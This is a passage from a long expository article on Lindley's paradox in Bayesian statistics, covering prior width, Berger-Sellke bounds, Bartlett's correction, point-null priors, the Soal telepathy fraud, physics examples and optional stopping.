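The prior on θ under the alternative can have any shape. It can be unbounded, discontinuous or made up of lumps, even infinitely many lumps that get arbitrarily close to θ0. It must have no lump at θ0 itself, but this is already guaranteed because the alternative is defined as θ differing from θ0. The prior must also be proper and the same at every sample size. If it contracts towards θ0 as n grows, the result may not hold. The null also needs a fixed prior probability above zero.

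The formula for R assumes normal measurements with a known standard deviation. Lindley noted that many test statistics are approximately normal in large samples, and Lovric extends the paradox to most regular statistical models, in which the likelihood narrows around the best-fitting value in proportion to 1/√n. The proof still works if, as n grows, the likelihood at any fixed distance from θ0 becomes negligible relative to its peak, while the likelihood at θ0 stays above some fixed positive fraction of the peak.

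### One fixed prior, or a new one for each result

The proof shows that, for every alternative prior, a just-significant result gives the null a probability of at least 95% once the sample is large enough. No single sample size is large enough for every prior, because for any n, some alternative prior makes the same result count against the null.

Berger and Sellke worked out how far such a choice of prior can reduce the null's probability. For each class of distributions they considered, they found the alternative prior least favourable to the null, given the observed result. At p = 0.05 and c = 1/2, the lowest possible probabilities of the null are as follows.

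- If any distribution is allowed, the minimum is 0.128. The least favourable prior places all of the alternative's probability on θ = x̄, the value that fits best.
- If the prior must be symmetric about θ0, the minimum is 0.227. Half of the probability is then on the sample mean and half on its mirror image, so half of it is wasted.
- If the prior must also have a single peak at θ0, the minimum is 0.290. The least favourable prior is uniform and extends about 2.8 standard errors on either side of θ0.
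- If the prior must be normal and centred on θ0, the minimum is 0.321, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 standard errors.

None of these figures depends on n, because the least favourable priors are fixed in standard errors, not in the units of θ. The least favourable normal prior has a standard deviation of 0.169 when n = 100 and σ = 1, and of 0.00169 when n is a million. Each bound therefore describes a different prior at each sample size and does not contradict the limit.

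The next table shows the probability of the null given a result with z = 1.96, for increasing values of n. The priors are the least favourable ones for 100 measurements, and they stay the same as n increases.

| Least favourable prior at n = 100 | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on 0.196 | 0.128 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| Half on 0.196, half on −0.196 | 0.227 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
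| Uniform from −0.278 to 0.278 | 0.290 | 0.764 | 0.970 |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.169 | 0.321 | 0.713 | 0.961 |

The prior that was least favourable to the null at n = 100 becomes one of the most favourable at n = 10,000, because the sample mean is then only 0.0196, very far from the single value possible under the alternative.

Berger and Sellke used these priors to set limits, not as opinions anyone might have held before seeing the data. If even the prior least favorable to the null leaves it with a probability of 12.8%, then nobody who began at 50% can conclude from p = 0.05 that the null has only a 5% chance of being true. To get down to 5% with a symmetric prior, a person would have to start with a probability of only 15% on the null and place the remaining 85% where it counts most against the null, which Berger and Sellke call "blatant bias".

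P-values and posterior probabilities thus disagree in samples of every size, though less sharply than in Lindley's paradox. All four minimum probabilities are below 50%, so the result can still count as evidence against the null, but not as strong evidence. The gap persists at smaller p-values. At p = 0.01 the minimum is 0.035 for an unrestricted prior and 0.133 for a normal one, and at p = 0.001 they are 0.0044 and 0.0235. For z above 1.68, the unrestricted minimum is more than 1.25 times the product of z and the p-value. Berger and Sellke suggest subtracting one from z before judging it by the usual standards, so that a z of 2 would count as only mild evidence and a z of 3 as significant. Even this may overstate the case against the null, since it is based on a lower bound.

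A lower bound of this kind also cannot justify rejecting the null. A high bound shows that the null is still credible, but a low one doesn't show that the null is improbable, because the actual probability could be anywhere above the bound and may be far above it in large samples. At p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, for example, the normal prior with standard deviation σ gives the null a probability of 12.4%, more than five times the minimum for normal priors. Berger and Sellke therefore recommended reporting the Bayes factor for a wide range of priors, so that readers could pick the one closest to their own opinion.

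The size of the bounds depends on the assumption of normal errors. Berger and Sellke considered a single measurement whose error follows a Cauchy distribution, where extreme readings are common. A p-value of 0.05 then requires a reading 12.7 units from the null value, and the null's minimum probability over symmetric, single-peaked priors is 0.064, close to the p-value. But for any fixed prior, a sufficiently extreme reading barely changes the null's probability, because such a reading is about equally probable under the null and the alternative.

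## The width of the prior over the alternatives

Lindley's sample sizes depend on the length of the interval over which the alternative prior is spread, which the 1957 formula left out. The prior was uniform, so over an interval of length I its density must have height 1/I to make the area under it 1. Lindley used a height of 1 for any length. The British statistician Maurice Bartlett corrected this in a short note later the same year.

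With the missing factor restored, the formula is

probability of the null = A / (A + σ/(I√n)),

and the odds on the null are I times what Lindley's version gives. An interval ten times as long makes each value in it a tenth as probable, including the values that fit the data, so the alternative predicts the data a tenth as well.

At the 5% level with c = 1/2, the strong conflict now takes about 105,700 · σ²/I² measurements. With σ = 1, that is about 1,060 measurements for an interval of length 10, 10.6 million for one of length 0.1, and a single measurement for one of length 325. In each case the interval is about 325 standard errors long when the conflict appears, so the sample mean lies well inside it unless θ0 is close to one end.

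The correction also stops the result from depending on the units of measurement. A σ of 1 metre is 100 centimetres, so Lindley's formula would require 10,000 times as many measurements after a change from metres to centimetres. The corrected formula depends on σ and I only through the ratio σ/I, which has no units.

Wagenmakers and Ly report that Lindley agreed and apologised, and that Maurice Kendall added an editorial note to Bartlett's paper observing that the general argument and the examples still stood. Kendall was right about both. The limit holds for any fixed interval length I, and in the telepathy example the success rate lies between 0 and 1, so I really is 1. Bartlett, as quoted by Cousins, thought that the correction made the null's posterior probability "much more arbitrary". He was also right, because the data do not determine I.

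Cousins notes that the Bayes factor's dependence on the width of the prior can surprise people who use Bayesian methods mainly for estimation, where the prior's influence usually fades as data accumulate. With 100 measurements, σ = 1, θ0 = 0 and z = 2.5, the sample mean is 0.25. If the alternative is true, a normal prior with standard deviation 1 gives an estimate of 0.2475, and one with standard deviation 10 gives almost exactly 0.25. The Bayes factor for the null is 0.46 with the narrower prior and 4.4 with the wider one. More data would bring the two estimates closer together, but for small effects the Bayes factors would still differ by a factor of about ten.

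### An infinitely wide prior

Someone with no opinion about the width might spread the alternative's probability evenly over the whole number line. Bartlett considered this and called the result a "silly answer", because as the width I grows, σ/(I√n) tends to zero and the null's posterior probability tends to 1 whatever the data are.

A uniform prior on the whole line is improper because the area under it is infinite. This does no harm in estimation, where the prior's constant height cancels when the posterior is rescaled to have area 1. In a test of a point null, the height affects only the probability of the data under the alternative, so it does not cancel. The choice of height is arbitrary, yet a height of 0.001 gives a Bayes factor in favor of the null a thousand times as large as a height of 1 does.

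The textbook *The Bayesian Way* (2025) calls this Bartlett's paradox and stresses that the order of the limits matters. For any finite width, a sufficiently extreme sample mean counts against the null, but if the width goes to infinity first, no sample mean is extreme enough. With 100 measurements and z = 5, for example, a normal prior would need a standard deviation of about 27,000σ before the Bayes factor favoured the null.

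Wagenmakers and Ly show that Jeffreys had met the problem in 1935, when he wrote that without any knowledge of the range of possible values, no number of observations would justify inferring a real difference. In 1948 he argued that such ignorance is unrealistic, because the mere suggestion that a quantity is zero "corresponds to some presumption that it is fairly small". Robert finds nothing paradoxical in the case of an infinitely wide prior, because a person who is completely undecided about θ under the alternative has no grounds for choosing the alternative over a definite value. That is a good reason to avoid infinitely wide priors, but it doesn't determine how wide a finite one should be.

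### More data or a wider prior

Statisticians often name Bartlett's result after Lindley. *A Note on Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Robert, 1993) defines the paradox as a point null always being accepted as the variance of the prior under the alternative goes to infinity. *On the mathematics of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox* (Villa and Walker, 2017) attributes the same result to Lindley. Lovric objected to both in November 2025. Lindley's formula has no term for the width of the prior, so he cannot have been studying what happens as that width increases. He let the sample size n grow and kept the prior fixed. In the other limit, which Lovric calls "Bartlett's Anomaly", the data stay the same and the prior widens.

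Lovric is right about the history, but the confusion has a mathematical source. For a normal alternative prior with mean θ0 and standard deviation τ,

Bayes factor = √(1 + k) · exp(−z²k / (2(1 + k))), where k = nτ²/σ².

The sample size and the width enter only through k, so at a fixed z, multiplying the sample size by 100 has the same effect as making the prior ten times as wide. This is why Robert wrote in 2013 that the two interpretations are mathematically equivalent. Lovric's claim that they have different mathematical structures is too strong, at least for this prior.

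In Bartlett's problem, the data stay fixed and the null gains support only because the prior over the alternatives widens. A definite opinion about which effects are plausible prevents this. In Lindley's problem, n grows at a fixed z, so the estimate moves towards θ0 and the null gains support under any fixed prior. A solution to Bartlett's problem may therefore not solve Lindley's. Lovric gives three examples: nonlocal priors, whose density is zero at θ0; intrinsic Bayes factors, which use part of the data as a training sample to construct a usable prior; and fractional Bayes factors, which use a fraction of the likelihood for a similar purpose.

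### Shrinking the lump as the prior widens

Robert (1993) proposed reducing the lump as the prior over the alternatives widens. In large samples, the Bayes factor for the null is inversely proportional to g(θ0), the height of the alternative prior at θ0. Robert set the prior odds on the null equal to g(θ0), so the height cancels from the posterior odds. For a normal prior with standard deviation τ, centered at θ0, and a single measurement with σ = 1, the lump is 1/(1 + τ√(2π)).

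As τ goes to infinity, the posterior probability of the null then approaches a limit that depends on the data. The limit is 0.055 at z = 1.96, where the p-value is 0.05, and 0.014 at z = 2.576, where the p-value is 0.01. The limit is close to the p-value only for significant results. At z = 0, the p-value is 1 but the limit is 0.285.

With this remedy, the null's posterior probability still rises as n grows. Cancelling g(θ0) makes that probability A / (A + σ/√n) after n measurements, with A = 0.0584 at z = 1.96. This is Lindley's formula before Bartlett corrected it, and it again reaches 95% at about 105,700 measurements. Expressing θ in standard errors would remove the dependence on n, but only by making the lump smaller in larger experiments. In 1937, Jeffreys had called a prior probability that varies with the number of observations "absurd".

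By 2013 Robert considered the construction flawed. Changing a density at a single point does not change any probabilities, so g(θ0) is not uniquely defined. Requiring the density to be continuous at θ0 fixes its value there, but the rule still sets a ratio of probabilities equal to a density, and a density depends on the units of θ. Robert still thought the size of the lump could help in dealing with improper priors.

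Villa and Walker examine what happens if the lump shrinks in proportion to τ^(−β).

- If β is less than 1, the null's posterior probability still tends to 1.
- If β equals 1, as in Robert's remedy, the posterior probability tends to a value above zero while the prior probability tends to zero.
- If β is greater than 1, the posterior probability tends to zero for any data.

They call the middle case incoherent, because no evidence can raise a prior probability of zero. This objection applies only when τ is infinite. With τ = 1,000, Robert's lump is about 0.04%, and Bayes's theorem applies as usual. But a lump that small expresses a strong opinion against the null, so it is poorly suited to representing no opinion.

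Villa and Walker conclude that the width has to be finite and propose a way to choose it. They base the lump on the information a researcher would expect to lose by wrongly discarding the alternative, which gives 1/(1 + exp(τ²/2)) when σ = 1. They then choose τ so that a true null has a 5% chance of ending with a posterior probability below 5%. For a single measurement, this gives τ = 2.11 and a lump of about 9.7%. The Bayesian test then agrees with the 5% test in rejecting the null at z = 1.96, but only because they calibrated it to do so. If a researcher kept the same prior, a result at the 5% level would make the null 95% probable at about 324,000 measurements.

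Adjusting the weight to the width is also useful in clinical trials. Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, study trials that supplement a small control group with data from earlier patients. The prior for the control group's mean combines a narrow distribution based on those patients with a wide one, which should dominate if the new patients respond differently. In their example, a wide component with a variance of 10¹⁰⁰ never dominated, however badly the old and new data disagreed. They call this Lindley's paradox, though it is Bartlett's limit, and neither component puts a lump of probability on an exact value. They show that a very wide component can work if researchers choose its variance and the prior weights together.

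### How the width can reverse the evidence

The width of the prior over the alternatives can determine which hypothesis the evidence favours. The table shows this for 100 measurements that give z = 2.5 (p = 0.012), with a prior probability of 50% on the null.

| Standard deviation of the alternative prior | Bayes factor for the null | Probability of the null |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05σ | 0.60 | 37% |
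| 0.23σ | 0.18 | 15% |
| σ | 0.46 | 31% |
| 2.26σ | 1.00 | 50% |
| 10σ | 4.4 | 81% |
| 100σ | 44 | 98% |

A very narrow alternative predicts almost the same data as the null, so the Bayes factor is close to 1. As the prior widens, it gives more probability to effects near the observed one, and the evidence against the null increases until the prior's standard deviation reaches about 2.3 standard errors. Widening the prior further gives more probability to effects too large to fit the data, which weakens the evidence against the null. Once the prior's standard deviation passes 2.26σ, the same data favour the null.

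Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, proves that there is exactly one such crossing point whenever z is beyond 1 in either direction. It satisfies

(1 + k) ln(1 + k) = z²k.

Setting τ = σ in this equation gave the break-even values of z for different sample sizes. Lovric instead holds the data fixed and solves for the break-even width, the τ at which the data favour neither hypothesis. This shows how close a given analysis is to favouring the other hypothesis. The break-even width is much larger for more extreme results. With 100 measurements, it is 0.64σ for z = 1.96 and 9σ for z = 3. If z is between −1 and 1, no normal prior centred on θ0 makes the data favour the alternative.

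Lovric describes the reversal as a conflict within Bayesian inference, since two Bayesians with the same data can reach opposite conclusions. In one example, with 50 measurements and z = 2, a prior standard deviation of 0.8σ gives a Bayes factor of 0.83 in favor of the null, and one of 1.5σ gives 1.47. These factors lie on opposite sides of 1, but both are weak evidence. If both analysts start with a 50% probability for the null, one ends at 45% and the other at 59%. The default prior in the statistics program JASP, a Cauchy distribution with scale 0.707, gives a Bayes factor of almost exactly 1 for these data.

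In a trial with 5,000 measurements and z = 1.96, the Bayes factor for the null is 0.62 with a prior standard deviation of 0.05σ and 20.7 with one of 2σ. The null's posterior probability is then 38% or 95%, so only the analyst with the wider prior finds a strong conflict with the significance test. Lovric considers both priors scientifically defensible and points out that both analysts would compute the same p-value. But this agreement doesn't make the p-value a better measure of the evidence, because it results from leaving out the prior over the alternatives.

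A convention could settle the width, and many default methods set τ equal to σ, the spread of a single measurement. Jeffreys justified this choice by arguing that nothing else in the problem provides a scale. Strangely, the choice can produce different Bayes factors for two studies that provide the same information about θ. In an example from his 1937 work, Jeffreys considered an estimate of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.5. He thought that it might deserve further attention if it came from five fairly precise observations, but not if it came from 100 observations with a standard error of 5 each. With τ = σ, the Bayes factor for the null is 0.46 in the first case and 1.39 in the second. They differ only because the convention gives the second study a much wider prior. Cousins adds that in particle physics the overall precision often comes from many separate calibrations, with no obvious single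 measurement to supply σ.

### A prior that narrows as the sample grows

Bartlett escaped the paradox by reasoning that people who expect small effects collect large samples, so the width of the alternative prior might reasonably shrink in proportion to 1/√n. A researcher who expected effects of two standard deviations, for example, would be unlikely to plan a trial with 5,000 patients. Cousins traces the idea through later work by Donald Andrews (1994) and David Cox (2006). Cox argued that a test is usually worth doing only if the null is nearly true or the real value is fairly close to it. The economist Edward Leamer had similarly called a lump combined with a diffuse prior "a peculiar and unlikely blend of knowledge and ignorance".

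If the prior variance is kσ²/n, with k constant, the earlier formula for a normal prior still applies, but n no longer affects the Bayes factor at a given z. With k = 100 and z = 1.96, the Bayes factor is 1.5 whether there are a hundred measurements or a hundred million, and the null's probability rises from 50% to 60%. At z = 1.96, a weak conflict occurs exactly when k is above 41.6, whatever the sample size.

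The drawback is that the null can never gain strong support. The Bayes factor is largest at z = 0, where it equals √(1 + k). With k = 1, that raises the null's probability from 50% to at most 59%, and with k = 100 to at most 91%. A million measurements whose mean is exactly θ0 would support the null no more than ten would. Wagenmakers and Ly consider this the main objection, because Jeffreys required that any clearly stated hypothesis could be accepted on a moderate amount of evidence. The Bayes factor also becomes a significance test with a different cut-off. With k = 100, it counts against the null whenever |z| exceeds 2.16, which happens for 3.1% of true nulls at every sample size.

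The planning argument also has limited scope. Wagenmakers and Ly point out that it does not apply to observational studies, and that researchers may collect large samples because they have funding or because online surveys are cheap. In particle physics, Cousins finds that an experiment's precision often has little to do with the plausible size of the effect. For example, one experiment looked for a rare decay of a particle called the kaon. Earlier work had ruled out rates above about 10⁻⁸, and the new experiment aimed for a precision of 10⁻¹² because the technology allowed it, not because theory predicted an effect of that size.

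Bartlett's suggestion is most plausible as a comparison between studies. Two teams that investigate different questions with different sample sizes may well have different priors, and the fixed-z limit need not apply to them. But if one team plans for 100 measurements and then takes 10,000, it has no reason to change its prior for θ. With that prior fixed, support for the null again increases as n grows at the same z.

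*Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox*, by the physicist Andrew Fowlie, shows that a prior that makes the sample size irrelevant must have a density proportional to 1/|θ − θ0|. This prior gives equal probability to ranges of distance from θ0 that span the same ratio, such as 0.001 to 0.01 and 0.01 to 0.1. The area under the density is infinite both near θ0 and far from it, so the prior is improper. Cutting it off at a smallest and a largest distance makes it proper, and the Bayes factor then changes slowly as the sample grows, until the estimate approaches the smallest distance.

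For σ = 1 and z = 1.96, the next table compares a version that covers distances from 0.001 to 10 with the normal prior of standard deviation 1.

| Measurements | Bayes factor, cut-off prior | Bayes factor, normal prior |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.04 | 1.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 14.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.6 | 147 |
| 10,000,000 | 34 | 463 |

Fowlie's prior is also much less sensitive to Bartlett's limit. Fowlie shows that the Bayes factor for the null cannot exceed about 4 if the two cut-offs move towards zero and infinity at the same rate. Its limit is 2, because half of the prior ends up so close to θ0 that it predicts the data as well as the null does, while the other half predicts effects far too large. With fixed cut-offs, the conflict still arises in large samples. At ten million measurements, the sample mean is only 0.0006 from θ0, closer than any value the alternative allows. As the sample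 grows further, the null's advantage grows faster than under the normal prior.

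## Whether one exact value deserves its own probability

All the calculations so far have given θ0 a lump of prior probability. Lindley accepted that this needed a defence. The paradox arises only if such a prior is reasonable in some of the problems where scientists commonly use significance tests.

1. In some problems, one exact value differs in kind from every other value, however close.
2. A rational person's prior should give that value whatever probability the person thinks it has of being exactly right.
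3. A smooth density gives every exact value a probability of zero.
4. In those problems, therefore, the prior needs a lump.

The third step is mathematics. To support the second, Lindley cited a theorem that the American statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954, that anyone whose choices satisfy a few mild axioms must act as if they had a prior. The theorem does not determine the shape of the prior, so most of the dispute is about the first step. Lindley borrowed one argument for that step from Jeffreys, that singling out a value for testing is itself evidence that the value is special and likely to be true. He then gave two examples, from genetics and telepathy.

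### Values fixed by a mechanism

The genetic example is linkage, the problem behind Haldane's primrose. Genes on different chromosomes recombine at a rate of exactly 1/2 because of the way reproductive cells form. Lindley gave that value a prior probability of (m − 1)/m for a species with m pairs of chromosomes of roughly equal length, which gives Haldane's 11/12 for twelve pairs and 96% for 23. Lindley cared less about the size of this lump than about the special position of 1/2, which is the true rate for most pairs of genes.

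This lump is a frequency as well as a degree of belief. A geneticist who tested thousands of random pairs of primrose genes would find the point null true in about eleven cases out of twelve. The alternative prior is the weak part, because Haldane assumed that rates very close to 1/2 were, if anything, a little less common than others, whereas genes far apart on one chromosome can also separate at such rates. Putting more of the alternative's probability near 1/2 would mean that the conflict appeared only in larger samples, but it would not remove the lump.

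Lindley analysed a similar case from forensic science in 1977, and Shafer reconsidered it in *Lindley's Paradox* (1982). Police find a fragment of glass on a burglary suspect and measure its refractive index, which describes how strongly it bends light. If the fragment came from the broken window, its index equals the window's; otherwise, its index is a random draw from those of window glass in general. The lump is the prior probability that the fragment came from the window.

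Suppose the refractive index varies between windows with a standard deviation 100 times the standard error of measurement. Suppose also that the broken window's index is about average and the fragment's measured index differs from it by 2.5 standard errors. The p-value is 0.012, which counts against a match. But an unrelated fragment would come that close only about 2% of the time, and the Bayes factor favours a match by 4.4 to 1.

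Shafer did not think that a court should accept such reasoning, because the expert would have to admit that the two measurements disagree, then add that a chance resemblance would be an even greater coincidence. He objected to the alternative prior. When it is wide and meant to express ignorance, it works like strong evidence against the narrow range of values that the measurements support. Even a prior based on real frequencies may come from the wrong population of windows, and Shafer wanted a method that could discount it for such doubts. These objections do not apply to the lump, since a fragment either came from the window or did not.

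In Lindley's telepathy example, the subject guesses among five equally likely cards, so the success rate without telepathy is exactly 1/5. Lindley proposed putting a lump of prior probability on that value, equal to one's prior belief that the subject has no telepathic powers. He thought this example less convincing than linkage because people are prejudiced about telepathy.

### What investigators found in the telepathy data

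Lindley's figures came from fraudulent experiments by Samuel Soal, a mathematics lecturer in London. According to Scott (1988), in *S.G. Soal*, the case against Soal developed from his work with an earlier subject, Basil Shackleton. A participant reported seeing Soal change ones into fours and fives on the score sheets. In 1973 Scott and a colleague found statistical traces of that change in three of the 40 sittings, including the one the participant had described. Five years later, Betty Markwick showed that Soal's supposedly random target lists repeated runs of digits from earlier sessions, with extra digits inserted that were nearly always hits.

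The Mrs Stewart of Lindley's paper was Gloria Stewart, a later subject. The psychical researcher Donald West writes in Psi Encyclopedia's *Samuel George Soal* that he and Markwick began to examine her records in 2000. They found that most of the score sheets and nearly all the guess sheets were altered copies, some with crude imitations of the witnesses' signatures. On the surviving originals, some of the target digits that produced hits differed from their neighbours in ink or alignment. Markwick thought that Soal had probably swapped in false guess sheets during the sessions, with guesses placed to match digits that were easy to alter. West concluded that none of the Stewart experiments was trustworthy.

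In 1957 Lindley called the evidence for her powers "rather strong". The calculation did show that the recorded success rate was not 1/5, but fraud would explain that just as well as telepathy. Suppose that before seeing the scores, someone gave fraud a probability of one in a thousand and telepathy one in a million, and that both predict the scores equally well. After seeing the scores, that person would give fraud a probability of 99.9%.

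The fraud also affects the size of the lump. At a 1959 meeting in London, Good described the null in such experiments as the absence of telepathy together with an honest and accurate procedure. The rate is exactly 1/5 only if both conditions hold. Experimenters sometimes cheat or make mistakes, so someone who is almost certain that telepathy does not exist should put a lower probability on 1/5 than on the absence of telepathy.

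### Exact zeros in physics

Cousins argues that particle physics has many null hypotheses that people seriously believe. In the Standard Model, the accepted theory, the photon's mass is exactly zero, and a physicist who measures that mass puts most of the prior probability on zero.

Physicists also took the decay rate of the proton to be exactly zero until 1976, when Gerard 't Hooft found a process by which the Standard Model allows protons to decay. The formula for its rate contains a factor of about 10⁻¹⁸⁷, so no experiment could distinguish the rate from zero. Experiments have looked for rates as low as one decay per proton in 10³³ years by monitoring nearly 10³⁴ protons in kilotons of water.

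In the kaon search described earlier, a modest extension of the Standard Model allowed the decay with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷ or less, far below the experiment's target of 10⁻¹². The physicists counted that possibility as part of the null. Cousins personally gave a new force about a 1% chance, which amounts to a lump of 99% on a null of almost no width. The first version of the experiment reached a precision of about 10⁻¹¹ and found nothing.

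The physicist Philip Anderson argued for a lump in 1992, when discussing a claimed fifth force of nature. In a passage quoted by Cousins, he says that anyone who assumes the force exists and merely measures its strength has given zero strength "an infinitesimal probability to begin with". Anderson would have given zero a probability of perhaps 1/2 and spread the rest over all the other strengths and ranges.

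Few physicists think that the Standard Model is the final theory, but Cousins argues that a superseded law can remain exact as a limit. Newton's mechanics becomes as accurate as one likes as speeds approach zero, and physicists expect the Standard Model to survive within a larger theory in the same way. This supports belief in an exact zero only where the larger theory also gives exactly zero, and the 1976 result replaced an exact zero with a tiny positive number.

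Imperfect instruments also make an exact value hard to test. *Testing Precise Hypotheses* (Berger and Delampady, 1987) reviews tests of point nulls and of very narrow ranges. Cousins attributes to Berger and Delampady the view that nobody can test an exact value in a physical theory unless the rest of the measurement model is also exact. Cousins replies that this is why experimenters spend much of their effort calibrating detectors. Calibration reduces bias but does not remove it. Once the statistical error is smaller than the remaining bias, a significant result may reflect the bias, even if the theory's zero is exact.

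Physicists also test nulls that almost nobody believes. The Standard Model predicted that top quarks would sometimes appear singly, and experimenters at Fermilab took as their null a Standard Model without that process. They rejected it at more than five standard errors. Physicists searching for a rare decay of the B_s particle into two muons also used a null of zero, although the theory predicted a few such decays in every billion. In both cases, a lump on zero would have misrepresented what physicists thought. These examples weaken Jeffreys's argument that singling out a value is evidence for it, since people sometimes choose a null just to show that they have detected something.

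### Whether any null is exactly true

Many statisticians deny that their own fields contain special values, and Cousins collects their statements. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Savage wrote in 1963 that in typical applications everyone concerned knows the null "to be false from the outset". Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin wrote in 1995 that realistic priors in social science have no lump at zero. Joseph Kadane had looked for about fifteen years for a null that deserved serious belief and found one, in a test of an astrologer. Stephen Vardeman went further and said that competent scientists treat all their theories as convenient fictions.

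Adrian Raftery disagreed with Gelman and Rubin, arguing that social scientists act as if they had lumps of prior probability at zero, because they often consider the possibility that an effect is small. This argument is weak, since a small effect is not a zero effect. Arnold Zellner argued more convincingly that physical laws such as E = mc² are exact hypotheses, and that it is wrong to exclude them in advance.

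The disagreement is largely about subject matter. Two groups that differ in income or education will differ at least slightly in almost anything else one measures, because many causes connect these things. The difference would be exactly zero only if those causes cancelled perfectly. In genetic linkage, by contrast, the causes that could move the recombination rate away from 1/2 are absent when the genes lie on different chromosomes.

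Even when an effect is plausibly zero, it can be hard to isolate. In the experiment with random event generators, the effect of thought on a machine may well be exactly zero, but the machine's own bias need not be zero, and a bias of 0.018 percentage points would produce the observed excess.

Lindley conceded much of this in 1957. He recognised that θ0 is sometimes "fundamentally different" from its neighbours, but that in other cases, which he thought were perhaps more common, researchers want to know only whether the null is approximately right, for example whether a treatment has little or no effect. Edwards, Lindman and Savage similarly described the null as a hazily defined small region, and thought a test of a sharp null inappropriate unless the null deserves special initial belief. When researchers care only whether the null is approximately right, the lump is at best a convenient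 approximation to a narrow range of values.

### Laws that could never become probable

Jeffreys's more general reason for the lump came from a problem about induction. As Etz and Wagenmakers recount, the philosopher C. D. Broad showed in 1918 that the usual way of expressing ignorance makes it almost impossible to confirm a general law.

Suppose that there are N apple trees, and nobody knows how many of them bear apples. Following Laplace, Broad treated every number from 0 to N as equally probable, so the law that all N bear apples has a prior probability of 1/(N + 1). Someone then examines m trees at random and finds apples on all of them. The law predicted this with certainty. Averaged over all the possible numbers, the probability of such a sample is 1/(m + 1). Bayes's theorem divides the one by the other and multiplies by the prior, which gives

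probability of the law = (m + 1)/(N + 1).

If the first thousand of a million trees all fit the law, the law has a probability of only 0.1%. To reach 95%, somebody would have to examine 950,000 trees. If the population is infinite, the probability is always zero.

Jeffreys called this result "preposterous". The remedy that Wrinch and Jeffreys proposed was a prior probability for the law that does not depend on N. Haldane's 1932 paper contains the resulting formula for a very large population, with a lump c on the law and the rest spread evenly over all other proportions:

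probability of the law = (m + 1)c/(mc + 1).

With a lump of only 1%, the law's probability rises to 91% after a thousand trees without an exception, and to 95% after 1,900. As the number m of such trees grows, the probability tends to 1 however small the lump is.

A single counterexample reduces the probability of a universal law to zero, however large its lump of prior probability. One of Haldane's examples of a law that might hold without exception was that no hydrogen atom has an atomic weight between 1.9 and 2.1. That same winter, Harold Urey and colleagues announced the discovery of deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an atomic weight of about 2.01.

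An opponent of lumps can reply that science does not need exact laws. Under Broad's prior, a thousand successes already give the next tree a 99.9% probability of bearing apples, and make it more than 99.99% probable that at least 99% of all the trees do. This is enough for most practical purposes, but not for predictions without limit. The same prior gives only a 0.1% probability that the next million trees will all bear apples, while the 1% lump gives at least 91%. Physicists make a prediction without limit when they apply a conservation law to every collision in the universe. The argument shows that they need a lump, or something very like one, to be rational, but it gives researchers who expect exceptions no reason to use one.

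### Stopping when the result looks good

Another argument for the lump concerns experimenters who choose when to stop. With a flat prior on θ and no lump, the posterior is a normal curve centred on the sample mean with a standard deviation of σ/√n. Its central 95% interval is the same as the usual confidence interval, so an experimenter who keeps measuring can always get it to exclude θ0 eventually, even when θ0 is the true value. If the experimenter checks after every measurement, the chance of this happening is about 37% within the first 100 measurements and about 53% within the first 1,000.

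The statistician Peter Armitage raised this problem with Savage at the 1959 meeting, whose proceedings appeared as *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962). Armitage considered it a defect that Bayesian methods ignore the stopping rule. He asked whether a determined experimenter could be sure of pushing the null value as far into the tail of the posterior as desired.

Savage said no, and gave a simple example. An urn contains either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. An experimenter draws balls, putting each one back, until the evidence for the mostly red urn exceeds 10 to 1. Every red ball multiplies the evidence by 3 and every black ball divides it by 3, so the experimenter needs three more reds than blacks, which gives 27 to 1. If the urn is mostly black, the probability of ever reaching that lead is 1/27, no matter how long the experimenter keeps drawing.

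If the null is true, the probability that the evidence against it ever reaches k to 1 is at most 1/k. This is because each sequence of results that ends when the evidence first reaches k to 1 is at least k times as probable under the alternative as under the null. The probabilities of all such sequences add up to at most 1 under the alternative, so they add up to at most 1/k under the null. With a lump of 1/2, for example, an experimenter who tries to push a true null below a posterior probability of 1/21 will fail at least 95% of the time.

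The same factor of √n that produces Lindley's conflict also provides this protection. With the normal alternative prior of standard deviation σ, evidence of 20 to 1 against the null requires a z of 3.27 at 100 measurements, 3.90 at 10,000 and 4.45 at a million. If sampling continues under a true null, z will eventually pass a fixed threshold of 1.96, but its extremes grow more slowly than the z required for 20 to 1 evidence.

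Savage discussed a smooth prior spread widely around zero, and an experimenter who wants to convince others that θ is positive when it is negative. The experimenter's probability of multiplying the odds by 10 is at most a tenth on average over the prior, but if θ is very slightly negative, the experimenter is almost sure to succeed. Savage replied that a person with this prior was confident from the start that θ was not so close to zero. That is a fair answer for someone who really holds such a prior, but not for someone who thinks θ may be exactly zero. With a lump of prior probability at zero, the bound holds at zero itself.

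The guarantee works in only one direction. If an effect is real but tiny, an experimenter who wants to support the null can stop collecting data when the Bayes factor favours it, and the limit on the chance of success again holds only on average over the alternative prior.

Barnard, who had originally persuaded Savage that stopping rules do not matter, gave some support to Armitage's worry. By 1959 he held that they are irrelevant only when the rival hypotheses are specified. Applying Bayes's theorem requires a specified rival to compare with the null. If a telepathy researcher vows to continue until the significance level reaches one in ten thousand, Barnard suggested looking at how long that took. If it took a long time, the result would be very weak evidence of telepathy. The Bayes factor with a lump on 1/5 leads to the same judgement, because a given z is weaker evidence against the null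 when n is large.

### How large the lump should be

In a 1987 comment that Cousins quotes, George Casella and Roger Berger called Jeffreys's usual lump of 1/2 on the null unrealistic. They argued that researchers often do experiments to disprove the null, and would not bother if they expected to fail half the time.

A smaller lump of prior probability on the null doesn't change the Bayes factor. At z = 1.96 with 10,000 measurements, the normal alternative prior gives a Bayes factor of 14.7 in favor of the null. This raises the null's probability from 50% to 94% for one reader, from 10% to 62% for a second, and from 1% to 13% for a third. Only the first comes close to Lindley's strong conflict, but all three should regard this significant result as evidence for the null.

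A prior probability of 1/2 on the null value is too low for linkage in the primrose and far too low for Cousins's kaon. Hundreds of searches for physics beyond the Standard Model have failed to reject the Standard Model, and leading journals publish these results because they constrain new theories. Casella and Berger's description fits fields where researchers choose hypotheses they expect to reject.

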